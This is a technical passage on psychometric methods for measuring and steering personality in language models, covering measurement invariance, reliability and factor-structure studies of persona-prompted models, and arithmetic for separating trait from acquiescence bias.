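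Hayduk (2016), in *Improving measurement-invariance assessments*, makes the opposite complaint, that researchers are too lenient at the configural level. They accept a first model that fits only approximately and then focus on comparing its parameters. If that model is wrong in both conditions, equal loadings may mean little.

Many researchers take a middle position, partial invariance, in which they keep most loadings and intercepts equal and free the few that clearly differ. When Perazzo and colleagues compared schoolchildren in Brazil and the United Kingdom, the main obstacle to invariance was an item asking whether children had avoided smiling because of how their teeth looked, the only item purely about appearance. After they freed that item's parameters, the rest of the scale met the scalar criteria. Reise, Widaman and Pugh took a similar approach to mood ratings from Minnesota and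 China in *Confirmatory Factor Analysis and Item Response Theory* (1993). Putnick and Bornstein found reports of partial invariance for about a third of the tests they reviewed.

Researchers disagree about how many items have to stay the same. A common answer is two, which Leitgöb and colleagues trace to papers from 1989 and 1998. Some later studies found that partial invariance isn't enough for comparing means, while a detailed simulation from 2019 found that it works under various conditions. Case B shows why two items may be too few in a steering study. Two of its four items are invariant, but a researcher can't tell from the data which two, and the estimated trait change is either 0 or 1.6 depending on which pair they assume is invariant.

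Another option, approximate invariance, is to let the parameters differ slightly. In the Bayesian version, the researcher assumes in advance that differences between conditions centre on zero and have a small variance. With a variance of 0.01, about 95% of the differences should lie within 0.2 of zero. According to Leitgöb and colleagues, this works best when there are many groups and many small differences that cancel out. They advise caution when the differences are large or systematic. Steering deliberately pushes a model in one direction, so its side effects on the items may well be systematic. Approximate invariance therefore seems less suitable for steering than for surveys of thirty countries.

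A steering team can also calculate how much the non-invariant items matter. When the loadings are equal, the change in the mean score is

$$\Delta\bar{x} = \bar{\lambda}\,\Delta\kappa + \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\Delta\tau_i,$$

where λ̄ is the average loading and *k* the number of items. If one item out of ten has an intercept shift of 0.5, it adds 0.05 to the score. A team that observed a rise of 0.8 could then attribute 0.75 to the trait, provided that it has some independent reason to believe that the other nine intercepts did not all move together. If five of the ten items have shifts of 1.2, they add 0.6, and only 0.2 of the rise is left for the trait.

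## PaLM models prompted with trait adjectives

In *Personality Traits in Large Language Models*, Serapio-García, Safdari and colleagues (2023) made the fullest early case that a questionnaire designed for humans can validly measure personality in a language model. They first tested whether the unsteered models' scores were reliable and valid. They then steered the models with trait adjectives and compared the resulting scores with text that one of the models wrote under the same prompts.

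The original experiments used PaLM, a model family Google introduced in 2022. An expanded preprint covers 18 models, adding six Llama 2 models from Meta, four from Mistral AI, and OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4o mini and GPT-4o. The journal version, which also covers 18 models, appeared in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in December 2025, according to Cambridge Judge Business School's *Personality test shows how AI chatbots mimic human traits* (2025). Much stronger models have since replaced all of these, so the numbers are only of historical interest. The design is still worth studying because few steering studies have tested their questionnaires as thoroughly.

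### How 50 biographies became 1,250 respondents

In each prompt, the team told the model to answer in a way that matched a short biography, such as that of an aquarium owner who is allergic to peanuts and hopes to own a ferret. The prompt continued with an introductory phrase (such as "Thinking about the statement"), a questionnaire item and the response scale. The team used 50 biographies, five introductory phrases and five wordings of the scale, and treated each of the 1,250 combinations as one simulated respondent.

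The team then used the same combinations for every test, adapting the scale wording to each one. The aquarium owner therefore has an extraversion score on two questionnaires, and the team could correlate 1,250 such pairs. The team gave the model each item separately, so earlier answers could not influence later ones. For PaLM, the team recorded the most probable option, which removed random variation. Two items could therefore correlate only if the biography or the wording affected both.

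This is much better than running one prompt 1,250 times, but the effective sample is smaller than 1,250 because each biography appears 25 times. If scores from the same biography correlated at 0.5, the design effect would be 13, and the sample would be about as informative as 96 independent respondents. Some biographies are also near-duplicates, such as two about a widow who wants to be a famous photographer. A few mention traits outright, such as "usually very shy". *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?* (2025) warns that results from designs like this could depend on the personas chosen.

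### Reliability and agreement between two questionnaires

The main questionnaire was the IPIP-NEO, which has 300 items, 60 for each trait. The second was the 44-item Big Five Inventory (BFI). The table gives the range of Cronbach's alpha across the five IPIP-NEO scales. It also gives the average correlation between the two questionnaires for the same trait (convergent) and for different traits (discriminant, ignoring the sign). The number in most model names is the size in billions of parameters.

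| Model | Alpha | Convergent | Discriminant | Average difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PaLM 62B | −0.55 to 0.67 | 0.05 | 0.29 | −0.24 |
| Flan-PaLM 8B | 0.75 to 0.93 | 0.69 | 0.46 | 0.23 |
| Flan-PaLM 62B | 0.84 to 0.96 | 0.87 | 0.46 | 0.41 |
| Flan-PaLM 540B | 0.95 to 0.98 | 0.90 | 0.39 | 0.51 |
| Llama 2 70B | −0.63 to 0.07 | 0.00 | 0.03 | −0.02 |
| Llama 2-Chat 70B | 0.81 to 0.93 | 0.80 | 0.39 | 0.42 |
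| GPT-4o | 0.95 to 0.97 | 0.90 | 0.42 | 0.48 |

PaLM 62B and Llama 2 70B are base models, trained only to predict text. The others were also trained to follow instructions, called instruction tuning, and this made the largest difference. Even the smallest Llama 2-Chat model, at 7B, had alphas of 0.76 to 0.85, while the base model Llama 2 70B had alphas near or below zero. Results also improved with size among the Flan-PaLM models.

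The team required a convergent correlation of at least 0.60 and an average difference of at least 0.40. Seven of the 18 models meet both thresholds, although *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?* counts eight as highly reliable and valid.

The high alphas are less impressive than they look because alpha rises with the number of items. With 60 items, an average correlation of only 0.24 between items gives an alpha of 0.95. The team therefore also required two other reliability indices to reach 0.70, but these sometimes disagreed with alpha. Base PaLM scored almost 1.00 on McDonald's omega, an index based on factor analysis, on the same scales where its alpha was as low as −0.55. The team suggests that the model may have answered some items with all 5s or all 1s. A reliable scale can also lack the right factor structure, and *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a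 Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) describes cases in which a high alpha masked this problem.

The gap between 0.90 and 0.39 for Flan-PaLM 540B is stronger evidence. If the scores reflected only a tendency to give flattering answers, different traits would correlate about as strongly as the same trait does across questionnaires. But both questionnaires use five-point self-ratings and were given to the same simulated respondents, so by Campbell and Fiske's standard their agreement is closer to reliability than to validity.

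Correlations also don't show whether two questionnaires agree on a change in the mean. Median agreeableness on the BFI rose from 3.33 in Flan-PaLM 8B to 3.89 in Flan-PaLM 540B, but it did not rise noticeably on the IPIP-NEO, even though the two questionnaires ranked personas in much the same order within the 540B model. A steering study could have the same problem if it relied on a convergent correlation to justify comparing scores before and after steering.

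### Eleven related scales

The team also tested criterion validity by giving each simulated respondent 11 scales for qualities that correlate with personality in people. The scales covered positive and negative mood, four forms of aggression, the values of achievement, conformity and security, and two beliefs about one's own creativity.

Instruction-tuned models mostly reproduced the human pattern. Flan-PaLM 540B's conscientiousness scores correlated at 0.74 with achievement, 0.73 with conformity and 0.59 with security. In the medium-sized tuned PaLM models, openness correlated with the creativity scales at 0.59 to 0.84, but the correlations were negative in base PaLM. For agreeableness and aggression, model size mattered more than instruction tuning.

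Social desirability would produce a similar pattern. A respondent who gives flattering answers will score as agreeable and unaggressive, extraverted and cheerful, open and creative. The 11 scales are also self-ratings, so they can't distinguish flattering answers from a real trait. Serapio-García and colleagues recognised the general problem, which psychologists call common method bias, so they later tested generated text.

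### Nine levels of each trait

The team steered the models by adding adjectives to the biographies. They expanded the psychologist Lewis Goldberg's list of opposites, such as "silent" and "talkative", to 104 adjectives, and used qualifiers to create nine levels per trait. For extraversion, the level 4 description included "a bit silent" and "a bit timid", and the level 9 description included "extremely talkative" and "extremely bold". Combining five traits, nine levels and 50 biographies produced 2,250 prompts.

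In the steered PaLM models, IPIP-NEO scores closely followed the prompted trait levels, with a rank correlation of at least 0.92 for every trait. The table shows median scores at levels 1 and 9.

| Trait | Flan-PaLM 8B | Flan-PaLM 540B | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extraversion | 1.67 to 4.12 | 1.07 to 4.98 | 1.02 to 4.90 |
| Agreeableness | 2.37 to 4.12 | 1.23 to 4.69 | 1.07 to 4.66 |
| Conscientiousness | 2.01 to 4.28 | 1.12 to 5.00 | 1.23 to 4.85 |
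| Neuroticism | 1.62 to 3.66 | 1.15 to 4.77 | 1.27 to 4.60 |
| Openness | 2.34 to 3.88 | 1.30 to 4.78 | 1.12 to 4.42 |

Agreeing with every item can't explain shifts this large, because the reverse-keyed items would keep the score below 5.00. Social desirability also can't explain the very low conscientiousness that the level 1 prompts produced, because low conscientiousness is undesirable.

A more plausible explanation is that the models matched the items to the adjectives. The team had assigned the adjectives to the IPIP-NEO's 30 facets, the narrower traits that make up the Big Five, and a psychometrician wrote an adjective for any facet that had none. The prompts so covered the same content as the test used to score the models. In the team's favour, they scored steering with the IPIP-NEO rather than the BFI, whose items, such as "I see myself as someone who is talkative", are closer to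 the prompts' wording.

When the team steered one trait at a time, the untargeted traits seem to have changed only modestly. In Flan-PaLMChilla 62B, a version of Flan-PaLM that Google trained on more text, median openness stayed near 3.00 while the other traits moved. Conscientiousness and neuroticism drifted more.

In a harder experiment, Serapio-García and colleagues set all five traits at once, each to extremely low or extremely high. For Flan-PaLM 540B, the average gap between the low and high medians was 2.53 points, almost a third smaller than the 3.67 points when they steered one trait at a time. They describe the two levels of control as similar. For Llama 2-Chat 70B, the gap fell from 3.14 to 1.33.

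### Status updates written under the same prompts

The team then asked Flan-PaLM 540B to write social media status updates, 100 for each of the 2,250 steering prompts. They scored the updates with Apply Magic Sauce, a program trained to predict personality from people's status updates. The program's training data had never been public, so Flan-PaLM is unlikely to have learned from it.

The rank correlations between a trait's prompted level and its text score were 0.77 for agreeableness, 0.74 for extraversion, 0.72 for neuroticism, 0.68 for conscientiousness and 0.47 for openness. Questionnaire and text scores for the same trait correlated at 0.55 on average, compared with 0.38 in an earlier study of people. The team concluded that the questionnaire captures latent personality signals that also appear in the model's behaviour.

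The first set of correlations shows that the prompts changed what the model wrote, which many steering studies never check. The conclusion about latent signals is weaker, because the prompt influences both the questionnaire answers and the updates. If an adjective list makes a model both choose 5 on "talkative" items and write about parties, the two scores will correlate even if nothing else connects them.

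A partial correlation would remove the part due to the prompted level:

$$r_{qt\cdot p} = \frac{r_{qt} - r_{qp}\,r_{tp}}{\sqrt{(1-r_{qp}^2)(1-r_{tp}^2)}}.$$

Here *q* is the questionnaire score, *t* the text score and *p* the prompted level. Among the 450 prompts that targeted extraversion, the prompted level correlated at 0.97 with the questionnaire score and at 0.74 with the text score. The two scores should therefore correlate at about 0.97 × 0.74 = 0.72 even if only the prompted level connects them. The reported average correlation of 0.55 can't be used directly in the formula because it also covers prompts that targeted other traits. A fairer test would be to compare the 50 personas at one level, such as level 7, and see whether those with higher extraversion scores also write more extraverted updates. The team has published its data, so other researchers could try this.

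The comparison with people is also uneven. Few people are naturally at the extremes of a trait, but the team deliberately spread the model's prompts from "extremely" low to "extremely" high, and a wider spread usually raises a correlation.

The writing task also stayed close to the prompt. The researchers asked for updates that "reflect the person's character and description". They hoped the model would rarely copy the adjectives, but one of the highest-scoring samples for openness includes "I'm pretty adventurous and spontaneous", and "spontaneous" is one of the adjectives for high openness. Status updates are also largely self-description, so although they are better evidence than a second questionnaire, they don't show how the model would treat someone in an argument or a negotiation. Serapio-García told Cambridge Judge Business School that, with the same prompts, a chatbot can call itself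 very agreeable and still behave aggressively in real tasks. A follow-up, *Psychometric Personality Shaping Modulates Capabilities and Safety in Language Models* (2025), examines how such prompts affect performance on other tasks.

### Validation without the adjectives

The reliability figures, the correlations between questionnaires, and the 11 criterion measures all come from prompts without trait adjectives. The steering experiments kept the same biographies and basic instruction, so the two conditions are similar, but the team did not repeat those checks at each trait level. The comparison with generated text used steered prompts but pooled all nine levels.

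The team also did not compare factor structure across levels. They decided against conventional factor analysis, partly because 50 reused biographies did not provide enough independent variation. That concern is reasonable, but it also weakens their omega values, which depend on factor analysis. They also argued that they did not need to check factor structure if the scores were reliable and had convergent, discriminant and criterion validity. This may be enough for comparing personas within one condition, but comparing means between conditions still requires scalar invariance.

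An exploratory factor analysis covered the unsteered answers of 13 models. For Flan-PaLM 540B and GPT-4o, over 72% of the items loaded on the expected factor. For Llama 2-Chat 7B and Mixtral 8x7B Instruct, a tuned model from Mistral AI, the figure was under 45%. Even in the better models, some factors correlated only weakly with the ordinary score for the same trait: 0.38 for neuroticism in Flan-PaLM 540B and 0.41 for extraversion in GPT-4o.

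The steered data could not support a full invariance test, because each level had only 50 respondents per trait and their answers hardly varied at the extremes. For example, Flan-PaLM 540B's median conscientiousness score at level 9 was 5.00, so at least 26 of the 50 personas gave the top-scoring answer to all 60 items.

A few non-invariant items could not have produced the result at those extremes, because nearly every item has to move from one end of the scale to the other for the median to go from 1.12 to 5.00. That leaves open whether the trait moved or the prompt shifted all the answers together, which an invariance test can't determine. The test would be more useful for smaller changes, such as the step from level 4 to level 6, where a few items could account for much of the difference. It would need several hundred distinct biographies at each level.

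## Factor structure in the answers of persona-prompted models

Serapio-García and colleagues chose not to test their questionnaires with conventional factor analysis. In the same year, Tom Sühr, Samira Samadi, Florian Dorner and Augustin Kelava ran one on different models, and the five traits did not appear. For their paper, *Challenging the Validity of Personality Tests for Large Language Models*, they gave the BFI-2, a 60-item revision of the Big Five Inventory, to GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2 70B Chat. These models are now several generations old, but few later studies of personas have looked at factor structure this closely.

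### One hundred personas, two ways of asking

The team took 100 short personas from PersonaChat, a public dataset. One describes a vegan who works in marketing, practises yoga daily and meditates a lot. The description names no Big Five trait, so if this persona scores higher on extraversion than another, the difference has to come from what the model associates with such a person.

Each persona answered the BFI-2 twice, once with every item in a fresh session and once with all the earlier items and the model's own answers in context. The GPT models ran at temperature zero, so when items were asked separately, only the persona could make answers to different items correlate. In the shared context, earlier answers could also influence later ones.

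The team also tried leaving out the personas. Most items then got the same answer every time, even at a temperature of 1, so there was nothing to analyse.

The team also measured how readily the models agreed with statements, using the 50-item IPIP questionnaire without personas. They reverse-scored the reverse-keyed items, then subtracted the average for those items from the average for the forward-keyed ones. A respondent who strongly agrees with everything scores 4, and a consistent respondent scores about 0. The average was close to zero among roughly a million people who had taken the test online. GPT-4 scored 0.6, higher than 89% of those people, and GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 both scored about 1.5.

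### The missing blocks

The team looked for the five traits using principal component analysis, which summarises the answers to many items as a few weighted combinations, called components. They extracted five components and examined how strongly each item loaded on each.

In human data, these loadings form blocks. The 12 items for each trait, such as extraversion, load strongly on that trait's own component and weakly on the other four. Within each block, forward-keyed and reverse-keyed items have loadings of opposite sign, because people who call themselves outgoing tend to deny being quiet.

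None of the models produced these blocks, however the team asked the items. GPT-4's answers showed some separation between forward-keyed and reverse-keyed items. The other two models' answers showed hardly any when the team asked the items separately. Without that separation, personas that agree more with "outgoing" also tend to agree more with its opposite, so a component may reflect a general tendency to agree as much as any trait.

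A sample of 100 is small for this analysis, but its size is unlikely to explain the result. The random error in a correlation from 100 respondents is about 0.1, which would make the human pattern less clear but still detectable.

### High alphas and a factor model that failed

The team then fitted three confirmatory models. The first gives each trait a single factor. The second splits each trait into three facets, which for extraversion are sociability, assertiveness and energy level. The third models all 60 items and five traits together. The team considered the fit acceptable if the CFI was at least 0.95 and the RMSEA at most 0.06. Where the table has two figures, the first is for items asked in a shared context and the second is for items asked separately.

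| Respondents | Alpha | CFI, one factor per trait | CFI, three facets per trait | CFI, all five traits | RMSEA, all five traits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | 0.94 / 0.85 | 0.49 / 0.47 | 0.61 / 0.46 | 0.32 / 0.29 | 0.39 / 0.20 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.72 / 0.70 | 0.74 / 0.51 | 0.39 / 0.39 | 0.36 / 0.24 | 0.10 / 0.13 |
| GPT-4 | 0.92 / 0.90 | 0.78 / 0.74 | 0.55 / 0.50 | 0.58 / 0.53 | 0.12 / 0.12 |
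| People | 0.87 | 0.79 | 0.90 | 0.71 | 0.07 |

Llama 2 has the highest alpha in the table and the worst fit. This is possible because alpha depends on the average correlation between items and takes no account of how the correlations are arranged. Suppose a 12-item scale consists of two sets of six items. Items in the same set correlate at 0.6, and items in different sets don't correlate at all. The average correlation over all 66 pairs is 0.27, and alpha is

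$$\frac{12 \times 0.273}{1 + 11 \times 0.273} = 0.82.$$

A researcher who looked only at alpha would call this scale reliable, although it measures two unrelated things. Alpha is a sound estimate of reliability only if all the items reflect one factor equally strongly. The team also calculated hierarchical omega, which allows unequal loadings and facets, and it too was high for Llama 2 and GPT-4. But omega is sound only if its factor model fits the data, and here the model did not fit.

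The factor model did not fit any language model's answers, even without equality constraints, so the team could not run a multi-group comparison with people. They concluded from the misfit itself that the BFI-2 is not invariant between people and these models.

### The human data missed the cutoffs too

The human answers don't reach a CFI of 0.95 anywhere in the table. With one factor per trait, the CFI is 0.79 for the human answers and 0.78 for GPT-4's answers when the items share a context, and the RMSEA is 0.13 for both. These fits are too similar to justify rejecting GPT-4's answers for misfit while accepting the human ones. The team acknowledges that both fits are far below acceptable levels.

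The case against the language models therefore depends on the more detailed factor models. Adding facets raised the human CFI from 0.79 to 0.90 and lowered GPT-4's from 0.78 to 0.55. Soto and John, who created the BFI-2, also added an acquiescence factor, which captures a respondent's general tendency to agree. This brought the human fit to an acceptable level or very close to it. The software could not find a solution with this factor for the language models.

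GPT-4's fall to 0.55 is weaker evidence than it looks. The team specified the three facets as uncorrelated, which implies that a persona's sociability is unrelated to its assertiveness. If they had let the facets correlate, the fit could hardly have dropped, because a one-factor model is a facet model in which the facets correlate perfectly. So the drop may mean only that GPT-4's extraversion items move together across facets, which is not a defect in an extraversion scale. The human figure comes from Soto and John's analysis, and the comparison is fair only if they also specified the facets as uncorrelated.

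The last two columns have other problems. Their human figures come from the IPIP questionnaire, not the BFI-2. The five-trait model also has 130 parameters (loadings, residual variances and factor correlations) to estimate from 100 questionnaires, and large models tend to fit worse than they should in samples this small. The small sample could also explain why fitting the acquiescence model produced no solution.

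The missing blocks are better evidence, because the team compared people and language models on the same questionnaire with the same method and needed no cutoff. This kind of sample is also the most relevant to steering, since the personas vary while the model stays the same.

### Other personas, other structures

The result may depend on the personas. In *Applying Psychometrics to Large Language Model Simulated Populations*, Mercer, Martin and Swatton (2025) had GPT-4 write 310 fuller biographies, each with a name, age, occupation, hobbies and some facts about personality. GPT-4 then rated each character on 1,710 adjectives. The design copied a 2004 study of 310 people that supported HEXACO, a six-trait model of personality that adds honesty-humility to five traits similar to the Big Five.

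When the team extracted six factors, three were coherent and resembled the low ends of honesty-humility, extraversion and agreeableness, with alphas from 0.91 to 0.97. The other three had negative alphas. Factors resembling emotionality and conscientiousness appeared only when the team extracted a seventh factor. This is more structure than the 2023 study found, but GPT-4 had included personality facts in the biographies it wrote for the respondents, so the traits were partly built in.

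Mercer and colleagues also describe an experiment from *The use of ChatGPT for personality research* (de Winter, Driessen and Dodou, 2024). Answers from 2,000 generated personas to a ten-item Big Five questionnaire closely matched human results, but the correlations between traits changed when a second set of personas was used. A steering team that validates a questionnaire on one set of personas should therefore check it on another.

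Cipriani, Okopnyi and colleagues (2025) ran the multi-group test in *In Silico Development of Psychometric Scales*. They asked GPT-4o mini to answer as British people of a given age, gender and usually ethnicity, and compared about 300 simulated respondents with a similar number of real ones on each of four questionnaires, none of which measured the Big Five. On a 15-item scale about noticing climate change, the starting model already fitted too poorly, with a CFI of 0.894. On a 25-item scale about confidence with digital technology, the starting model fitted well, with a CFI of 0.953, but this fell to 0.937 with equal loadings and 0.906 with equal intercepts. Two new scales the team had developed from simulated answers reached scalar invariance.

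In the same study, Cipriani and colleagues also tested invariance between simulated men and simulated women, a comparison that bears more directly on steering because the two groups differ mainly in one word of the persona prompt. On the climate scale, making the loadings equal barely changed the fit, but making the intercepts equal cut CFI from about 0.82 to 0.64. On the technology scale, making the intercepts equal lowered CFI from 0.953 to 0.932, a drop about twice the usual limit. The team nevertheless describes the simulated data as fully invariant across gender.

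The model for the climate scale fitted badly from the start, so its figures should be read with caution. Still, on both scales, changing the gender in the prompt seems to have shifted some answers by more or less than the trait could explain. A prompt that says "extremely talkative" changes much more than one word, and may well have the same effect.

### Four hundred answers from one respondent

Peereboom, Schwabe and Kleinberg (2024), in *Cognitive Phantoms in LLMs Through the Lens of Latent Variables*, tested each model repeatedly instead of assigning it personas. In their study, 365 people completed a 60-item HEXACO questionnaire and a 42-item scale of dark traits, such as sadistic cruelty and entitlement. GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4 and GPT-4 Turbo each completed both about 400 times. To vary the models' answers, they drew a random temperature between 0 and 1 for each run.

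GPT-4 Turbo gave identical answers to some items in every run, so the team had to exclude it from the factor analysis. On the HEXACO questionnaire, the expected six-factor model had a mediocre fit to the human data, with a CFI of 0.75. For GPT-3.5 Turbo it produced impossible estimates, with correlations between factors above 1, and for GPT-4 it did not converge. When the team looked for other structures, the factors in the human data mostly made sense, but in both GPT models the first factor consisted almost entirely of reverse-keyed items, whatever trait they belonged to. Fixing the temperature at each of ten values did not produce a sensible structure either.

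An analysis of average scores would not have revealed any of this. GPT-3.5 Turbo scored higher than people on sadistic cruelty, which could be mistaken for evidence that the model is unsafe. But its honesty-humility scores correlated positively with all four dark traits, at 0.40 or 0.41, while in people the correlations ran from −0.33 to −0.57. Runs with higher honesty scores therefore also tended to have higher cruelty scores. GPT-4's correlations were negative, as in people, and a researcher might have concluded from them that the questionnaires worked, even though GPT-4's factor structure made no more sense than GPT-3.5 Turbo's.

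Peereboom and colleagues suggest that the traits may not exist in language models, but their sample can offer little support for this. The Big Five and HEXACO describe how people differ from one another, and one person who filled in the same questionnaire 400 times would not reproduce those differences. That person's answers would vary mostly because of slips and indecision on borderline items. The team raises this possibility and replies that even a single respondent's honesty and dark-trait scores should be negatively related. That seems doubtful, since correlations between people need not hold within one person.

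Repeated answers show the noise around one model's score, including how the model handles reverse-keyed items. A steering team needs to know this before calling a rise of 0.2 points an effect. But the team could not tell from four hundred steered and four hundred unsteered runs whether the items still measured the same trait.

### Differences between 244 models

The third kind of sample treats each model as one respondent, as a human study treats each person. Zierahn, Cachero and colleagues (2026), in *Personality Without Persons?*, gave a Big Five questionnaire to 244 models from 49 families. They chose it from five candidates after assessing content validity, meaning how well the items suit the trait and the respondent. Items written for people, such as "Talk to a lot of different people at parties", fell short, but items adapted for language models could reach a sufficient standard.

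Even with better wording, the answers did not separate into the Big Five. Four of the five traits merged, with pairwise correlations of at least 0.92. Differences between the 244 models accounted for only 3% of the total variance in scores, which makes the questionnaire a poor tool for describing any one model.

A test whose traits have merged might still detect steering, because a strong persona prompt can move a score from one end of the scale to the other, far beyond the ordinary differences between models. Merged traits are a bigger problem for identifying which trait has moved. If steering towards agreeableness also raises conscientiousness and lowers neuroticism, the steering could have changed those traits too, or the scales could all be measuring one broad tendency.

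Zierahn and colleagues found a possible reason for that tendency. Instruction-tuned models scored higher on socially desirable traits than their base versions, so mixing the two types in one sample would by itself make those traits correlate. The higher scores were an unintended effect of the tuning. This comparison is also the part of the study closest to steering, since instruction tuning is a form of fine-tuning.

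The panel can't show whether items keep their loadings and intercepts when a single model is steered. Its 244 models are also less independent than 244 people would be, because each family contributes about five models on average.

### Replacing human tests

Zierahn and colleagues conclude that the field needs evaluations developed for language models, and Sühr and colleagues argue for this at length in their position paper. In their view, it is an error to treat a model's score on a human test as a human trait, because the items and scoring were calibrated on people. They compare it to attaching a heart-rate monitor to a robot arm, where the monitor may display a number even though the robot has no pulse.

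Their worked example is the item "inventive, finds clever ways to do things". In a sample of 470 people, its loading on open-mindedness is 0.60, so the trait explains 36% of the variation in answers. For GPT-4 the loading is 0.25, so the trait explains about 6%. The GPT-4 data come from 100 repeated runs without personas, and the answers to 18 of the 60 items never varied, so the example has the same weakness as Peereboom and colleagues' study. The evidence from personas supports the argument better.

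Sühr and colleagues want researchers to look for dimensions on which language models actually differ. Anxiety and trust might mean nothing for a model, and some useful traits might have no human counterpart. They concede that basic questions are still open, such as whether a model counts as an individual or a population, and what a representative sample of models would be when thousands derive from a few base models. New items would not solve every problem, since *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* used a questionnaire designed for language models and still found a gap between self-reports and behaviour.

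Bai and colleagues, by contrast, argue that if a model is supposed to imitate human personalities, researchers should measure the imitation with the tests they use on humans. This is reasonable when researchers are studying the persona itself. A survey researcher who wants an extraverted character needs it to answer as extraverted people do, and a new set of machine traits would not help. The argument for new tests is stronger when a developer steers an assistant and claims to have changed the assistant itself.

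## Response bias in 56 models

Early chat models often agreed both that they were outgoing and that they were quiet. When a steered model's extraversion score rises, researchers therefore need to know how much of the rise comes from a greater tendency to agree with any statement. In *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact*, Meyer, Garcia and Wulff (2026) use simple arithmetic to separate this tendency from the trait. They gave personality and risk-taking tests to 56 models and concluded that the models differed mostly in response bias. They did not steer any of the models, but researchers who do can apply the same arithmetic to their own data.

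### Splitting answers into trait and bias

Meyer and colleagues describe the answer of respondent *i* to item *j* as

$$x_{ij} = m + k_j(\theta_i - m) + b_i + \varepsilon_{ij}.$$

Here *m* is the midpoint of the response scale (3 on a five-point scale), and θ is the respondent's trait level on the same scale. The keying *k* is 1 for a forward-keyed item and −1 for a reverse-keyed one. The response bias *b* is positive if the respondent tends to choose high numbers regardless of the item's content, and negative if the respondent tends to choose low ones. The last term is noise. This model is simpler than a factor model because it assumes every item reflects the trait equally strongly.

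A respondent with a trait level of 4 and a bias of 0.5 has an expected answer of 4.5 to "Make friends easily" and 2.5 to "Keep in the background". The trait pushes the two answers apart, while the bias raises both. Let *R_f* be the respondent's mean answer to the forward-keyed items and *R_r* the mean answer to the reverse-keyed items before reverse-scoring. On average, *R_f* equals θ + *b* and *R_r* equals 2*m* − θ + *b*. Subtracting one from the other cancels the bias, and adding them cancels the trait:

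$$\hat\theta = m + \tfrac{1}{2}(R_f - R_r), \qquad \hat b = \tfrac{1}{2}(R_f + R_r) - m.$$

For the respondent above, half the difference is 1, which gives a trait estimate of 4. Half the sum is 3.5, which gives a bias estimate of 0.5. A model that answers 4 to every item gets a trait estimate of 3 and a bias estimate of 1.

With many respondents, the correlation between *R_f* and *R_r* shows whether they differ more in trait or in bias. If they differ mainly in the trait, those with high forward means have low reverse means, and the correlation is negative. If they differ mainly in bias, both means rise and fall together, and it is positive. Provided that trait and bias are independent,

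$$\text{Cov}(R_f, R_r) = \sigma_b^2 - \sigma_\theta^2, \qquad \pi_b = \frac{\sigma_b^2}{\sigma_\theta^2 + \sigma_b^2} = \frac{1+\rho}{2},$$

where ρ is the correlation and π_b is the share of the variation between respondents that comes from bias. A correlation of −1 means that none of it does, and a correlation of 0 means that half of it does. Noise pulls the correlation towards zero, but this hardly matters when each mean covers at least 24 items, as here.

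### How the models differed from people

Meyer and colleagues tested 46 open-weight models with 1 billion to 70 billion parameters and ten proprietary models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Alibaba and xAI, all of them instruction-tuned. They gave each model the IPIP-NEO-300 without a persona, at temperature zero, with each item in a fresh session. Each model produced one set of answers and counted as one respondent. They compared the models with 20,993 people who had answered the same questionnaire. For each trait, 40% to 60% of the items are reverse-keyed.

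The table shows the correlation between forward and reverse means. The middle column leaves out five models that gave the same answer to all 300 items.

| Trait | All 56 models | 51 models | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Openness | +.73 | +.63 | −.73 |
| Conscientiousness | +.64 | +.57 | −.74 |
| Extraversion | +.81 | +.74 | −.75 |
| Agreeableness | +.61 | +.55 | −.69 |
| Neuroticism | +.68 | +.59 | −.82 |

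The correlations are positive for models and negative for people on every trait. They imply that bias accounts for 81–90% of the variation between models and 9–16% of the variation between people. Without the five constant responders, the range for models is still about 78–87%.

These percentages describe the models' raw answers. Big Five scores can contain much less bias, because reverse-scoring removes most of it from a nearly balanced scale. If bias accounts for 85% of the variation in raw answers, then, ignoring noise, it accounts for about 18% of the variation in scores on a scale with 60% forward-keyed items, 67% with 80% forward-keyed items, and 85% with only forward-keyed items. The title's claim that profiles are "largely a measurement artifact" therefore applies much better to unbalanced questionnaires than to the IPIP-NEO-300.

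The share was high partly because the models hardly differed in the trait. Their trait estimates clustered near the midpoint of the scale, while their bias estimates varied widely, with some models tending to agree and others to disagree.

More capable models were less biased, though the effect of size was weak. Among the open models, the correlation between absolute bias and log parameter count ranged from −0.14 to −0.25 and was not significant for any trait. Proprietary models were less biased than the open ones. Their median bias matched that of individual people on agreeableness and conscientiousness and was about double the human level on openness and extraversion.

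Meyer and colleagues also compare the models with the average person, and even the proprietary models look clearly more biased. But some people lean towards agreeing and others towards disagreeing, so averaging thousands of them cancels real biases as well as noise, which makes people look less biased than they are. The comparison with individuals is fairer, although ten proprietary models are too few for firm conclusions, and OpenAI and Anthropic have released newer models since.

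### Consistent answers without a trait

Response bias can also make a questionnaire look reliable. To study this, Meyer and colleagues added 24 measures of risk-taking from an earlier study of 1,507 people, bringing the total to 29 instruments. Some are self-ratings and others are choices between gambles. Keying applies to gambles too. If option B is always the risky one, a model that prefers the letter B will look risk-seeking.

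Cronbach's alpha depends on the average correlation between an instrument's items after reverse-scoring. Among the models, this average was much lower on instruments with more reverse-keyed items, with a correlation of −0.95 across the 29 instruments, compared with −0.41 for people. On instruments with few or no reverse-keyed items, the models' answers correlated at 0.61 on average and alpha reached 0.85 to 0.96, which most researchers would consider good or excellent. On balanced instruments, the average correlation fell to about zero, and one behavioural task had an alpha of −0.52.

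The response model explains this pattern. After reverse-scoring, the trait makes all the items rise and fall together. Bias does the same for two items with the same keying, but moves two items with opposite keying in opposite directions. On a long scale where a proportion *p* of the items are reverse-keyed, the average covariance between items is approximately

$$\sigma_\theta^2 + (1-2p)^2\,\sigma_b^2.$$

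When no items are reverse-keyed, the bias variance counts in full and alpha can't distinguish bias from the trait. The multiplier on the bias variance falls to 0.36 when a fifth of the items are reverse-keyed, and to zero when half are. That leaves the trait variance, which is large for people but small for these models.

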